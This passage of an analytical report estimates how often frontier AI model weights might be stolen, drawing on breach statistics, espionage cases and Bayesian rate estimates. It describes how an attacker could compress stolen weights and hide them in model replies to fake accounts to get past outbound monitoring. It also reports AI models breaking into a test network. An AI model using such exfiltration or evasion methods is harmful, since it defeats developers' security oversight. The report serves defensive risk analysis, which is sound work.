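De Oliveira and Fiser found 677,426 secrets on 1,754 servers. Unlike Wiz's figure, theirs has no denominator, because they included a server only if it exposed secrets, so it can't show what share of servers leak. About 98% of the secrets belonged to two broad categories, general-purpose keys and log-in tokens. Only 74 were keys for OpenAI's services.

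Thieves constantly search for exposed keys, so they have probably gained access to systems at some of the companies in Wiz's study. Yet no wave of confirmed weight thefts followed. Perhaps most of the keys gave access to nothing important, or their owners cancelled them in time. Thieves may also have used some of the keys without being detected.

### How long a theft takes

An attacker who reaches the weights still has to copy them out. At 10 megabytes a second, copying a 1-terabyte file takes 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, so a defender who needs a day to notice and respond would stop it before it finished. If the attacker first compressed the file to a sixteenth of its size, copying would take about an hour and three-quarters, which is too little time for that defender to respond.

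In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) studied how far an attacker could compress a model's weights to steal them. They assumed that the attacker had broken into the server and could read the unencrypted weights, so their results don't show how likely a break-in is. Companies already compress models to run them cheaply, but those models have to work immediately, whereas a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with extra training.

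The researchers cut the storage for a small model with 1.5 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, or about a fourteenth. After repair training, its score on a standard multiple-choice test fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. The score of a model with 7 billion weights fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per weight, although it received far less repair training. The researchers' claim that compression could reach 100 times or more is based on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals in a larger model, which they did not fully test.

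They also modelled the theft of a system like GPT-4, which they assumed to have 1.8 trillion weights taking up 3.6 terabytes. In this scenario the defender inspects all outgoing traffic, so the thief has to hide the data in the model's replies to as many as 200,000 fake accounts a day. If the defender has the same chance *p* of noticing each day and the theft takes *T* days, the thief finishes unnoticed with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*.

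Brown and colleagues set *p* at 0.1%. The table applies their formula to their assumptions, and the last column adds a more alert defender for comparison.

| What the model produces | Size of the copy | Days needed | Chance of finishing if *p* is 0.1% | Chance of finishing if *p* is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Full | 6,000 | 0.2% | Practically zero |
| Text | One thirty-second | 188 | 83% | Less than 0.01% |
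| Text and images | Full | 118 | 89% | 0.2% |
| Text and images | One thirty-second | 3.7 | 99.6% | 83% |

How much compression helps the thief depends heavily on the defender. A thief stealing an image-generating model from an inattentive defender would probably succeed even without compression. Against the more alert defender, the thief would almost certainly fail without compression but probably succeed with it. All four rows assume the defender already limits the server's outgoing data to roughly what users need. Without that limit, a thief could finish much sooner.

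The inputs are rough guesses. The researchers say the daily chance of detection depends heavily on the situation, and their model doesn't account for the possibility that faster copying is easier to notice. They also acknowledge that compressing an AI model to a thirty-second of its size is extreme. The figure of 200,000 accounts may also be too high, since the distillation campaigns Anthropic caught used about 24,000. With 24,000 accounts, the shortest theft in the table would take about a month.

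### Disturbing the power supply

*Bit2Watt* (2026) deals with interruption rather than theft, specifically the use of computing load to disturb a power supply. The basic idea is plausible because the chips in a training cluster often start and stop work together. Meta reported that when this happened during the training of Llama 3, without any attacker, its power use could swing by tens of megawatts.

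As with compression, an attacker would first need access, in this case enough control over a cluster to change its load. The result gives operators a reason to check how their equipment handles sudden swings in load. It does not count as an observed attack, and a power fault during training would have many more likely explanations.

### From a successful test to a yearly rate

Security tests can help estimate the chance that a serious attempt succeeds, but estimating the yearly risk also requires knowing how often serious attempts occur. Suppose good tests convinced an analyst that a capable team has a 20% chance of reaching a developer's weights and copying them out. The risk to each developer would then be about 10% a year if such a team attacks it once every two years, but 0.4% a year if an attack comes once every 50 years.

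More decoys and tests would do little to narrow that range. Decoys mostly record opportunistic attackers, and tests happen because a company invites or pays the testers, so neither measures how often a capable state decides to steal a model.

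## Rates borrowed from breaches in other industries

Five frontier developers add only five organisation-years of experience each year, so collecting a hundred would take two decades, and by then both the companies and their attackers would have changed. When insurers price a policy for a company that has never made a claim, they look at what happened to similar companies. Analysts of AI security can do the same with the thousands of breaches that other industries report each year. But a borrowed rate is only useful if the companies it comes from resemble the AI developer, and many of the best-known breach statistics aren't rates.

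### What three annual reports measure

The *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), by the research firm Cyentia Institute, comes closest to a true base rate. It uses a commercial database of more than 150,000 incidents compiled from breach notices, company filings, lawsuits and other public records. Cyentia counts each organisation's incidents in successive 12-month periods and fits a statistical model in which the rate can differ by industry, revenue and date. The estimated chance that a typical organisation has at least one incident in a year rose from 2.5% in 2008 to 9.3% in 2024. For the information sector, which includes software companies, it was 8.4%.

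These figures include accidental disclosures and system failures as well as cyberattacks. They also overstate the risk to an ordinary company, because Cyentia's denominator includes only organisations that appear in the incident database. Suppose there are 100,000 companies, 20,000 have had a recorded incident at some time, and 1,860 have one this year (all invented numbers). The yearly chance is 9.3% if we divide by 20,000 and 1.9% if we divide by 100,000. Cyentia defends its choice by arguing that companies prone to future incidents have probably had one already. That assumption is reasonable for frontier developers, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged break-ins.

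Cyentia also compares companies of different sizes. The last column multiplies the 9.3% by Cyentia's figures. The results are only a rough guide because Cyentia compares each group with the median organisation.

| Annual revenue | Chance of an incident relative to the median organisation | Rough yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $10 million | 0.60 | 6% |
| $10 million to $100 million | 0.67 | 6% |
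| $100 million to $1 billion | 0.80 | 7% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 1.20 | 11% |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | 2.49 | 23% |
| More than $100 billion | 3.46 | 32% |

The largest companies are about six times as likely as the smallest to have an incident in a year. Cyentia also compares the number of incidents in each size group with the number of companies that exist, including those not in its database. On that measure the largest companies score 620 and the smallest 0.53, a gap of more than a thousandfold. The second measure shows a larger gap partly because it counts repeat incidents, but probably mostly because only it includes the huge number of small firms with no recorded incident.

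Insurers' claim rates are a useful check because insurers know how many policies they have sold. Chubb received about 10 claims per 100 cyber policies from large companies in 2025, just over five from mid-sized ones and about one from small ones, according to Insurance Journal's *Chubb* (2026). The rate for large companies was about 15 a year earlier, so even a well-measured rate can change by a third in a year. Chubb's figures cover only insured companies and the incidents they chose to claim for.

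Repeat victims can also account for part of a high yearly rate. Claims Journal (2020) reported Cyentia's earlier estimate that one in four Fortune 1000 companies, the largest US companies by revenue, would have an incident in a given year. If every company had faced that chance every year, about 94% would have had at least one incident in a decade (1 − 0.75^10). Cyentia found that only 60% had. Some companies probably had several incidents while others had none, although the yearly estimate may also have been too high for the earlier part of the decade.

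Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) draws on more incidents in a single year, but it doesn't give the yearly chance of a breach. It covers more than 31,000 incidents from late 2024 to late 2025, including over 22,000 confirmed breaches, which Verizon defines as incidents where an unauthorised party definitely obtained data. Almost a hundred organisations, including police forces, forensic firms and insurance companies, supplied the cases. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) describes the data as a "sample of convenience", meaning that Verizon used the cases it could get.

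Verizon found that attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 31% of breaches and by misusing log-in credentials in 13%, but Cyentia, which uses a different sample and categories, ranks stolen credentials first. Outside suppliers or partners were involved in 48% of the breaches Verizon studied. These percentages can help a company decide what to defend first, but they don't measure how likely it is to be breached, because they describe only breaches that occurred.

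Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on over 500,000 hours of investigations into intrusions in 2025. The median intruder went unnoticed for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, outsiders told them in 34%, and the attackers told them in 14%. In ransomware cases, the attackers' share was 44%. A thief who wanted to keep the theft of a model secret wouldn't send a ransom note, so the victim would have to rely on its own monitoring or on outsiders to discover it.

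Espionage takes longer to discover. Endigest, which publishes AI-written summaries of technical articles, gives 122 days for espionage and for cases in which North Koreans took remote IT jobs under false identities. Even this is too low for espionage as a whole, because Mandiant can't measure intrusions that nobody has found. If one intrusion goes undiscovered for every one that Mandiant investigates, the median time to discovery for all of them is at least as long as the longest case in Mandiant's files.

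The table shows which of these figures are rates.

| Figure | Numerator | Denominator | A yearly rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.3% (Cyentia) | Organisations with an incident that year | Organisations in the incident database | Yes, but high for companies in general |
| About 10 per 100 (Chubb) | Claims by large companies in a year | Policies sold to large companies | Yes, for insured companies |
| 48% (Verizon) | Breaches involving an outside supplier or partner | Known breaches | No |
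| 34% (Mandiant) | Victims who learned of the intrusion from outsiders | Intrusions that Mandiant investigated | No |
| 14 days (Mandiant) | None, as it is a median time | None | No |

### When one loss outweighs all the others

Analysts borrow the size of losses as well as their frequency. Losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are rare but still common enough to make up much of the total. Verizon's *Breach Impact Study* examined about 38,000 US insurance claims with recorded losses. Half cost more than $83,000, one in ten more than $920,000, and one in forty more than $5 million. Losses above $5 million were therefore only four times as rare as those above $920,000, although the threshold is more than five times as high.

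The average loss can be much higher than the median. Verizon puts the average claim in the seven figures, at least twelve times the median. In Cyentia's data for 2015 to 2024, the median loss was $603,000 and the average was $14 million. Cyentia's losses are larger than Verizon's partly because companies' public records tend to include the cost of major incidents and omit that of minor ones.

Suppose 99 breaches cost $100,000 each and one costs $50 million (invented figures). The total is $59.9 million, 83% of it from the one large breach, and the average is $599,000. An analyst with records of only 50 breaches of the same kind has about a 61% chance of seeing no large one (0.99^50). In that case, the analyst would estimate the average at $100,000, a sixth of the true figure, and nothing in the data would show that large breaches were missing.

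Cyber claims from large companies are much more likely to be very large. NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025) found that 0.7% of claims from companies with revenue under $2 billion were for $5 million or more, compared with 24% of claims from larger companies. Combining the incident rate of large companies with the cost per incident of small ones would therefore badly underestimate a frontier developer's losses.

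A single attack can also cause most of the losses across many companies. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study, Tsunami Edition*, which examines extreme incidents that spread across several organisations, attributes more than $10 billion of losses to state-affiliated attackers. NotPetya, malicious software that Russia's military released in 2017, could account for most of this, because the White House estimated that it caused about $10 billion in damage.

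### Whether breaches are increasing

Heavy tails make trends hard to identify, because one enormous breach can make a year look like a turning point. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, tested whether data breaches in the United States had become larger or more frequent over the previous decade. They fitted Bayesian models to a public list of breaches to estimate whether, and how much, the probability distributions of breach size and frequency had changed over time. They found no significant increase in size or frequency.

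In *Evidence Shows Data Breaches Not Increasing*, Schneier quotes an explanation for why alarming reports had found an increase. Those reports added up breaches by year, and a rare, large event can make a year's total jump.

Later data partly revise this. Cyentia counted about 450 publicly reported incidents a quarter in 2008 and about 3,000 in 2024. The count levelled off in the middle of the 2010s, then rose quickly from about 2019 as ransomware spread. Cyentia attributes part of the early rise to new laws requiring companies to disclose breaches, which may have made more incidents public without more taking place. Its records also cover other countries and other kinds of incident, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other.

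Costs have probably risen too. Verizon found that the median insurance claim grew by about 80% between 2019 and 2024, while US consumer prices rose by about 23%. Edwards and colleagues measured the size of breaches by the number of records exposed, which doesn't necessarily rise with cost. Their warning about yearly totals still holds, but their finding of no increase is too old to show how often breaches happen now.

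The trend may be the opposite for the largest companies, which matter most here. Cyentia Institute found that the yearly chance of an incident fell for companies with revenue above $100 billion, although its report gives the fall as 50% in one place and a third in another. Applying the general increase to a frontier developer could therefore adjust the rate in the wrong direction.

### State attempts on closely guarded technology

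Most companies in these databases hold customer records and business documents, and most of their attackers want money. Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) puts the share of known breaches with an espionage motive at 13%. Verizon's industry figures range from 2% in healthcare and 3% in finance to 15% in manufacturing and 21% in education. The best comparison for a frontier developer may therefore be a small group of companies whose technology foreign governments have wanted.

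RSA, an American security company, made small devices that generated log-in codes for its customers' staff. In March 2011 it announced that intruders had stolen information about the devices. They had got in through an infected spreadsheet attached to an email. RSA later confirmed that attackers had used the stolen information against the defence company Lockheed Martin, which reported that it had stopped them. In 2012 the head of the NSA blamed China for the RSA theft. RSA's secrets were similar to model weights in that their value depended on nobody else having a copy.

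Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in updates to a network management program made by the software company SolarWinds, and up to 18,000 customers installed the updates. The intruders went deeper into the networks of about 100 companies and nine US government agencies, or 0.6% of the 18,000. In December 2020, more than a year after the intruders first entered SolarWinds, the security firm FireEye uncovered the operation while investigating a theft of its own hacking tools.

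ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. In 2018 a California jury found that a rival firm set up by former employees had stolen ASML's software secrets. In 2023 ASML disclosed that a former employee in China had taken data about its technology. ASML rejected suggestions that the first case was Chinese state espionage, and nobody has publicly shown that a government directed the second. Both cases involved insiders, as did the theft of Google's AI secrets.

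Microsoft had two serious breaches that began in 2023. In the first, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge log-ins and read the email of 22 organisations. The US State Department noticed the intrusion and alerted Microsoft, which never established how the key had left its systems. In the second, that November, Russian intelligence guessed the password of an old test account and went on to read the email of Microsoft's senior executives and security staff. Microsoft detected this about seven weeks later, in January 2024, and reported in March that the intruders had also accessed some of its source code.

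These cases show that governments and insiders can get valuable technology out of companies with large security budgets, and that the first weakness attackers exploit can be as ordinary as an old test account. But calculating a rate from these six thefts requires deciding how many companies were at risk and for how long.

### The thefts and targets missing from the list

This list includes only attacks that succeeded to some extent and were discovered, and it leaves out companies that no government tried to rob. Even the failed attack on Lockheed Martin became well known largely because of its connection to RSA.

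Adding undiscovered thefts to the data would raise the yearly rate of theft. Adding companies that escaped theft would lower it, because they add organisation-years without adding events. Adding failed attempts would leave the rate of theft unchanged but lower the share of attempts that succeed. An analyst who studied only the six thefts would find a 100% success rate regardless of the attackers' skill, because the list excludes failed attempts.

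Choosing companies because they later became victims would push the theft rate up. An analyst can reduce this bias by choosing the companies before looking for thefts, for example by taking a 2010 industry list of the leading makers of chips, security products and cloud software, then searching for incidents at every company on it over the next 15 years. This method still misses thefts that nobody disclosed, but it includes companies with no known thefts.

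Suppose such a list has 20 companies (an invented number), including all the victims above. Over 15 years they make 300 organisation-years, so six thefts give a rate of 2 per 100 organisation-years. If the list has 100 companies, the rate is 0.4. If it has 20 companies but only one theft in four ever becomes public, the true rate is 8. An analyst who counts only the thefts of the RSA secrets and the Microsoft signing key, because they most resemble the theft of model weights, gets 0.7 with the shorter list.

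### Fitting the rates to a frontier developer

A frontier developer faces more risk than an ordinary large company for several reasons. A single copy of its weights could be worth a great deal to a thief, and governments have strong military and economic reasons to want one. A developer that grows quickly also has to give new staff, offices and data centres access to its systems, perhaps faster than its security team can check them. Frontier developers also rely on many suppliers, and Cathedral got into Anthropic through supplier software.

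Other differences lower the risk. Frontier developers can afford good security teams. Cyentia suggests that large security budgets may help explain the fall in incidents at the biggest companies, though it calls this speculation. Fewer machines hold complete weights than hold staff passwords or customer lists, at least until the developer starts serving the model. The weights are also large, so they take longer to steal.

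Large file sizes are less of an obstacle to an intruder who copies slowly, though. Over the 122 days that Endigest gives for espionage cases, an intruder could copy a terabyte at about 95 kilobytes a second. That would be hard to distinguish from a large company's normal traffic.

Turning each difference into a multiplier can easily count the same thing twice. An analyst who starts from the rate for ordinary large companies might reasonably multiply it by ten because governments want the AI developer's technology. The same adjustment would be wrong for a rate taken from RSA, ASML and Microsoft, which are in the group because governments want their technology too. An analyst using that rate should adjust only for what is different about an AI developer, such as its faster growth or the size of its files.

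### How far the choice of class moves the answer

The table estimates how often an attacker steals a company's most valuable technology. The first two rows multiply Cyentia's chance of any incident by 13%, the share of breaches with an espionage motive. They then assume that one in ten espionage incidents ends in such a theft, but that figure is invented. The other rows use the six state and insider cases with the invented company lists.

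| Reference class | Calculation | Thefts per 100 organisation-years |
|---|---|---|
| Typical organisation in Cyentia's database | 9.3% × 13% × 10% | 0.12 |
| Companies with revenue of $10 billion to $100 billion | 23% × 13% × 10% | 0.3 |
| 100 companies with closely guarded technology | 6 ÷ 1,500 | 0.4 |
| 20 companies with closely guarded technology | 6 ÷ 300 | 2 |
| The same 20, if one theft in four becomes public | 24 ÷ 300 | 8 |

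The highest estimate is more than 60 times the lowest. Using the shorter list of guarded companies instead of ordinary large companies raises the rate about sevenfold, and allowing for undisclosed thefts raises it another fourfold. Most of the range comes from judgments about which companies resemble a frontier developer and how many thefts go undisclosed, so better data on ordinary breaches would do little to narrow it.

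The first two rows could also be too high, because they combine Cyentia's chance of an incident, which includes accidents, with a percentage from Verizon's sample that covers only confirmed breaches. However, espionage is harder to discover than extortion, so its share of known breaches is probably lower than its share of all breaches, which could make the two rows too low.

The estimates in the bottom rows are also uncertain, because their six events include two ASML cases with no proven state involvement and the SolarWinds operation, in which the attackers used the company mainly to reach its customers. Removing those three would halve the estimates. The shorter list of companies is probably the better comparison if it was drawn up before anyone looked for thefts, because a government has far more reason to steal from ASML than from an average company of the same size.

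A report should therefore give a range and explain each end. For example, it might put the yearly chance of a frontier developer losing its leading model's weights between 0.1% and 8%. The low end would come from treating the developer as an ordinary company, and the high end from treating it as one of a few prized targets whose losses mostly stay secret. The report should also list the invented inputs, so that readers who disagree with one can change it. The true rate could lie outside this range, which is not a confidence interval because no sampling method produced it.

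A single middle figure also needs an explanation, because it depends on how the middle is calculated. The geometric mean is about 1%, roughly eight times the low end and an eighth of the high end. The ordinary average of the two ends is about 4%. Someone who thinks the two ends are equally likely should use 4% to calculate average yearly losses, because the high rate would produce far more thefts than the low one.

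The low end of the table gives about a 6% chance of at least one theft among five frontier developers over ten years, and the high end gives about 98%. Both figures are before any adjustment for the AI companies' own record.

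## Estimating a rate from few or no recorded events

The public record up to December 2025 contains no confirmed theft of a leading model's weights. An analyst can use that record to adjust a rate borrowed from other industries or to estimate a rate from scratch, but either result depends heavily on a few assumptions.

### What a clean record rules out

If thefts happen independently at an average rate of *r* per organisation-year, the expected number over *n* organisation-years is *rn*. We can find the chance of seeing none by dividing that time into *m* equal intervals, each too short for more than one theft. The chance of a theft in any one interval is *rn*/*m*, so the chance of no theft in all *m* intervals is (1 − *rn*/*m*)^*m*. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(−*rn*), where e is about 2.718. This is the probability of zero events under the Poisson distribution, the standard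 formula for counts of independent events.

The next step is to ask how high the rate could be before a clean record became surprising. By convention, "surprising" means a chance of 5% or less:

e^(−*rn*) = 0.05

*rn* = ln 20 ≈ 3

*r* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If nothing has happened in *n* organisation-years, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n*.

If five frontier developers were each observed for four years (illustrative numbers) and no theft became public, the record would cover 20 organisation-years. The upper limit on the rate would be 3/20, or 0.15 thefts a year for each developer. At that rate, a developer's chance of at least one theft in a year is about 14%.

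The limit shows only that rates well above 15% a year are hard to believe. It is easy to misread as an estimate, but a rate of 0.01% a year would fit the same record of no events even better. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 300 organisation-years without an event, which is 60 years for five developers.

Pooling the five companies' records also assumes that they face similar risks. One company could have much weaker defences than the rest even if the group has no recorded events. A developer that relied only on its own four years of records would have a higher upper limit, 75%.

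### From a limit to an estimate

Most uses of a base rate need a single estimate as well as a limit. Bayesian statistics can provide that estimate. It starts with a prior, a set of weights on the possible rates chosen before looking at the record, and then adjusts those weights to fit the recorded events.

Analysts with little data often use the Jeffreys prior, which the statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed. For a Poisson rate, it weights each value of *r* in proportion to 1/√*r*. Its main advantage is that analysts get consistent answers whether they work with the rate or with, say, the average time between thefts.

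Multiplying these weights by e^(−*rn*), the chance of no recorded thefts at each rate, gives the updated weights. The average rate under the updated weights is 0.5 ÷ *n*, as if the record contained half a theft. For 20 organisation-years, that is 2.5% a year. The median is lower, about 1.1%, because a small chance of a high rate raises the average.

At a given rate *r*, the probability that all five developers avoid theft over the next year is e^(−5*r*). Averaging this over the updated weights gives √(*n* ÷ (*n* + 5)), which is √(20/25), or about 0.89. The chance of at least one theft among the five is therefore about 11%.

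These estimates depend on the choice of prior, and even more on whether one disputed event counts as theft. A flat prior, which is also reasonable, treats all rates as equally likely beforehand. It doubles the average to 5% a year and raises the chance for the group to 20%. If the four years include 2023 and the analyst accepts RAND's view that Meta's first Llama was a leading model that leaked, the record contains one event instead of none. The Jeffreys average then becomes 1.5 ÷ 20, or 7.5%, and the chance for the group rises to about 28%.

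### Thefts that never become public

The calculation so far holds only if every theft becomes public. If only a share *d* of thefts are both noticed and disclosed, public thefts happen at a rate of *r* × *d*, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−*rdn*). This is the earlier formula with *n* replaced by *d* × *n*, a smaller effective exposure. For example, if a quarter of thefts become public, 20 organisation-years with no public theft provide only as much evidence as five organisation-years known to have had no theft at all.

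| Share of thefts that become public | Effective exposure (organisation-years) | Upper limit per developer | Jeffreys average | Chance of at least one theft among the five next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 15% | 2.5% | 11% |
| Nine in ten | 18 | 17% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Half | 10 | 30% | 5% | 18% |
| A quarter | 5 | 60% | 10% | 29% |
| One in fifty | 0.4 | 7.5 thefts a year | 1.25 thefts a year | 73% |

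The answer in the bottom row comes almost entirely from the prior, because the record, with an effective exposure of under five months, contributes almost nothing. Neither this row nor any other evidence gives grounds to think that each developer loses its weights more than once a year.

The chance of a *public* theft next year is about 11% in every row. A lower disclosure share raises the estimated number of thefts, but it lowers the chance of hearing about each one by the same factor. Another year without a public theft therefore wouldn't help anyone choose between the rows. That would take evidence about how often thefts are disclosed, such as old thefts becoming public.

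For common attacks, analysts can estimate the share they are missing by comparing two lists of recorded attacks. In an invented example, victims have disclosed 20 break-ins, security firms have independently recorded 30, and ten appear on both lists. The security firms' list therefore contains half the disclosed break-ins. If it also contains half of all break-ins, the true total is about 60, though the two lists together contain only 40. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. The method fails if a break-in on one list is more likely to be on the other, which is probably true of large, conspicuous break-ins. It can't be used for the theft of leading models, because both lists are empty.

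Disclosure also takes time, so the record for the most recent year is the least complete. The public learned of the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI more than a year after it happened. If 25% of thefts from the first three years are public by now, but only 5% of those from the last year, the effective exposure falls from five organisation-years to four.

### Starting from a borrowed rate

The Jeffreys prior ignores what has happened in other industries. An analyst who trusts a borrowed rate can express it as *a* thefts in *b* organisation-years and add the developers' own record to it:

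estimated rate = (*a* + thefts observed) ÷ (*b* + effective exposure)

The Jeffreys prior sets *a* to 0.5 and *b* to zero. The table also uses 0.5 for *a*, but with values of *b* that match three of the borrowed rates, which rest on invented inputs. For example, a starting rate of 2% is equivalent to half a theft in 25 organisation-years.

| Starting point | Share of thefts that become public | Estimated yearly rate | Chance of at least one theft among the five next year |
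|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12%, as for an ordinary organisation | All | 0.11% | 0.6% |
| 2%, as for a short list of closely guarded companies | All | 1.1% | 5% |
| 8%, the same list corrected for secret thefts | A quarter | 4.4% | 17% |
| Jeffreys prior | All | 2.5% | 11% |
| Jeffreys prior | A quarter | 10% | 29% |

Twenty organisation-years without a recorded theft barely change the lowest borrowed rate, because at that rate a theft in that time was already unlikely, but they nearly halve the other two. The 8% rate assumes that one theft in four becomes public, so the developers' 20 organisation-years count as only 5. Counting all 20 would lower the estimate to 1.9% instead of 4.4%.

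The estimate also depends on how much weight the borrowed evidence gets. Counting in full the six thefts and 300 organisation-years behind the 2% gives 6 ÷ 320, or 1.9%, rather than 1.1%, because the 300 borrowed organisation-years far outnumber the 20 from frontier developers. A year at a chip-machine maker in 2015 is probably less informative than a year at a frontier developer, so I would give the borrowed record much less than full weight, though there is no formula for how much less.

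The only observed input in these tables is that nobody has publicly confirmed a theft. The analyst chooses the rest: which companies count as frontier developers, when the four years start, what counts as theft, how many thefts to assume stay secret, which prior to use and how much weight to give it.

### When old years count for less

All these estimates give a quiet year four years ago the same weight as a quiet year just ended. If attackers have become more capable since then, the older year is weaker evidence about the present. A simple correction is to count each year half as much as the one after it. Five developers then contribute 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + 0.625 organisation-years, or about 9.4. The upper limit rises from 15% to 32%, the Jeffreys average from 2.5% to 5.3%, and the chance for the group from 11% to 19%.

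With this discount, the total cannot exceed ten organisation-years, however long the clean record lasts, so the upper limit cannot fall below 30%. Adding the assumption that a quarter of thefts become public leaves only 2.3 organisation-years and raises the chance for the group to about 44%. Slow disclosure makes this worse, because the newest year counts most and the public knows least about it.

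The best reason to discount old data is that AI models are quickly getting better at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures how long a hacking task would take a human expert, then finds the longest tasks that models complete 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, almost a sixfold increase in a year. AISI had previously estimated a doubling time of eight months, and two newer models have since exceeded both trends. The measurement is rough for the longest tasks, because only six take an expert eight hours or more. But The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that a separate study by Lyptus Research found a similar doubling time of 5.7 months.

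In December 2026 AISI published results from a harder test, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research systems in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The headline's five hours is presumably the fastest run, since Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168.

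The rule of three also applies when every attempt succeeds. With no failures in 12 attempts, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/12, or 25%, so the true success rate could be anywhere from about 75% upwards. That range applies only to this network under these conditions, which favoured the attacker. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the testers had switched off the models' safeguards. Nobody was monitoring the network, and a badly configured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The goal was to recover an administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password), so the models didn't have to copy terabytes of data out unnoticed.

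Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He expected freely downloadable models to match Astra's hacking skills during 2027, which would let people use those skills without any AI company being able to monitor them.

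These findings concern what attackers could do, not how often they try. An intelligence service already had skilled hackers in 2023, so if it stole no model that year, that is still some evidence about how likely it is to steal one now. Criminals who couldn't have attempted such a theft in 2023 may be able to now, so their record from earlier years is almost no evidence. Halving the weight for each year back is a compromise between these two cases, and AISI's doubling times don't imply that particular figure.

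### Defenders gain too

However, defenders have the same AI technology as attackers. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, points out that they can use AI to check their own code for flaws before releasing it. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's NCSC, told Computer Weekly (*Ciaran Martin*, 2025) that he was optimistic about AI's potential to improve security but worried about powerful tools reaching new attackers. A frontier developer is unusually well placed to defend itself because it can use its best model on its own systems before anyone outside has access.

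Some test results also support this view. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found a sharp rise in the model's hacking ability but no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The model scored 52% for evading detection, compared with 51% for its predecessor. If attackers are getting better at breaking in but not at hiding, victims may notice a larger share of attacks than the pessimistic rows above assume.

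The table shows what the same record with no events implies if the risk has been rising, steady or falling. It converts each past year into the equivalent number of years at last year's level of risk.

| Yearly change in the rate | Exposure at last year's rate (organisation-years) | Upper limit for last year | Upper limit for next year if the trend continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 9.4 | 32% | 64% |
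| Stays the same | 20 | 15% | 15% |
| Halves | 75 | 4% | 2% |

If defenders are gaining on attackers, the early years were the most dangerous, so the absence of thefts in those years is strong evidence that the risk is low now. The top row has the same exposure as the simple discount, but an analyst who discounts earlier years because the risk is doubling should also expect it to double again.

I doubt that either extreme describes every attacker, and we can't tell from the tests which is closer, because AISI's network had no human defenders and Irregular's hardened targets were not a frontier developer's systems. Cathedral's break-in at Anthropic is a reason to doubt the bottom row, since Cathedral's AI agents found flaws in suppliers' software that the defenders had not already fixed.

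### Linked attacks break the formula

The Poisson formula assumes that thefts are independent, but the wave of platform breaches in October 2026 shows how badly this assumption can fail. Suppose all 14 breaches happened that month and were the only ones that year, which averages to about 1.2 a month. If breaches were independent and came at that steady rate, the chance of 14 or more in a given month would be less than one in ten billion.

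A quick check is to compare the average of the monthly counts with their variance, a measure of how widely they spread around the average. For Poisson counts the two are about equal. Here the variance is about 16, roughly 14 times the average, which is a clear sign of clustering.

Fourteen independent breaches in a year would give a 95% range for the underlying rate of roughly 8 to 23 a year. If all 14 belonged to one campaign, the analyst has seen only one event, and the 95% range for the rate of campaigns runs from about one every 40 years to five or six a year.

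The same problem affects a record with no events. Suppose the five frontier developers all run the same vulnerable software, so that any campaign that succeeds against one succeeds against all. Four years of watching all five then provide only four independent years of evidence, and the upper limit on such campaigns is 75% a year. The Jeffreys chance of at least one theft next year is still about 11%, since √(4/5) equals √(20/25), but the loss would be larger because all five models would be stolen together.

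Real developers share some software and suppliers but not all, so their combined record amounts to somewhere between four and 20 independent years. The release of a powerful hacking model could also raise the risk for all of them at once, even if the attackers using it were unconnected.

### How often an alarm is right

The share of thefts that become public depends partly on whether defenders believe their own alarms. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) shows why even a very accurate alarm can be wrong much of the time. It imagines a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions a day. Each intrusion leaves traces in ten records, so only 20 of the million records come from an intruder.

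Suppose the alarm catches 70% of the intruder's records and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000. On an average day it flags 14 of the 20 intrusion records and about ten of the 999,980 harmless ones. The chance that a flagged record really came from an intruder is therefore 14 ÷ 24, or about 58%. Bayes' rule gives the same calculation as a formula:

P(intrusion given alarm) = (0.00002 × 0.7) ÷ (0.00002 × 0.7 + 0.99998 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.58

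Catching every intrusion would raise the chance that an alarm is real to only about two in three. Cutting false alarms to one in a million harmless records would raise it to 93%, while a rate of one in a thousand would reduce it to about 1%. The false alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate because harmless records far outnumber records of intrusions.

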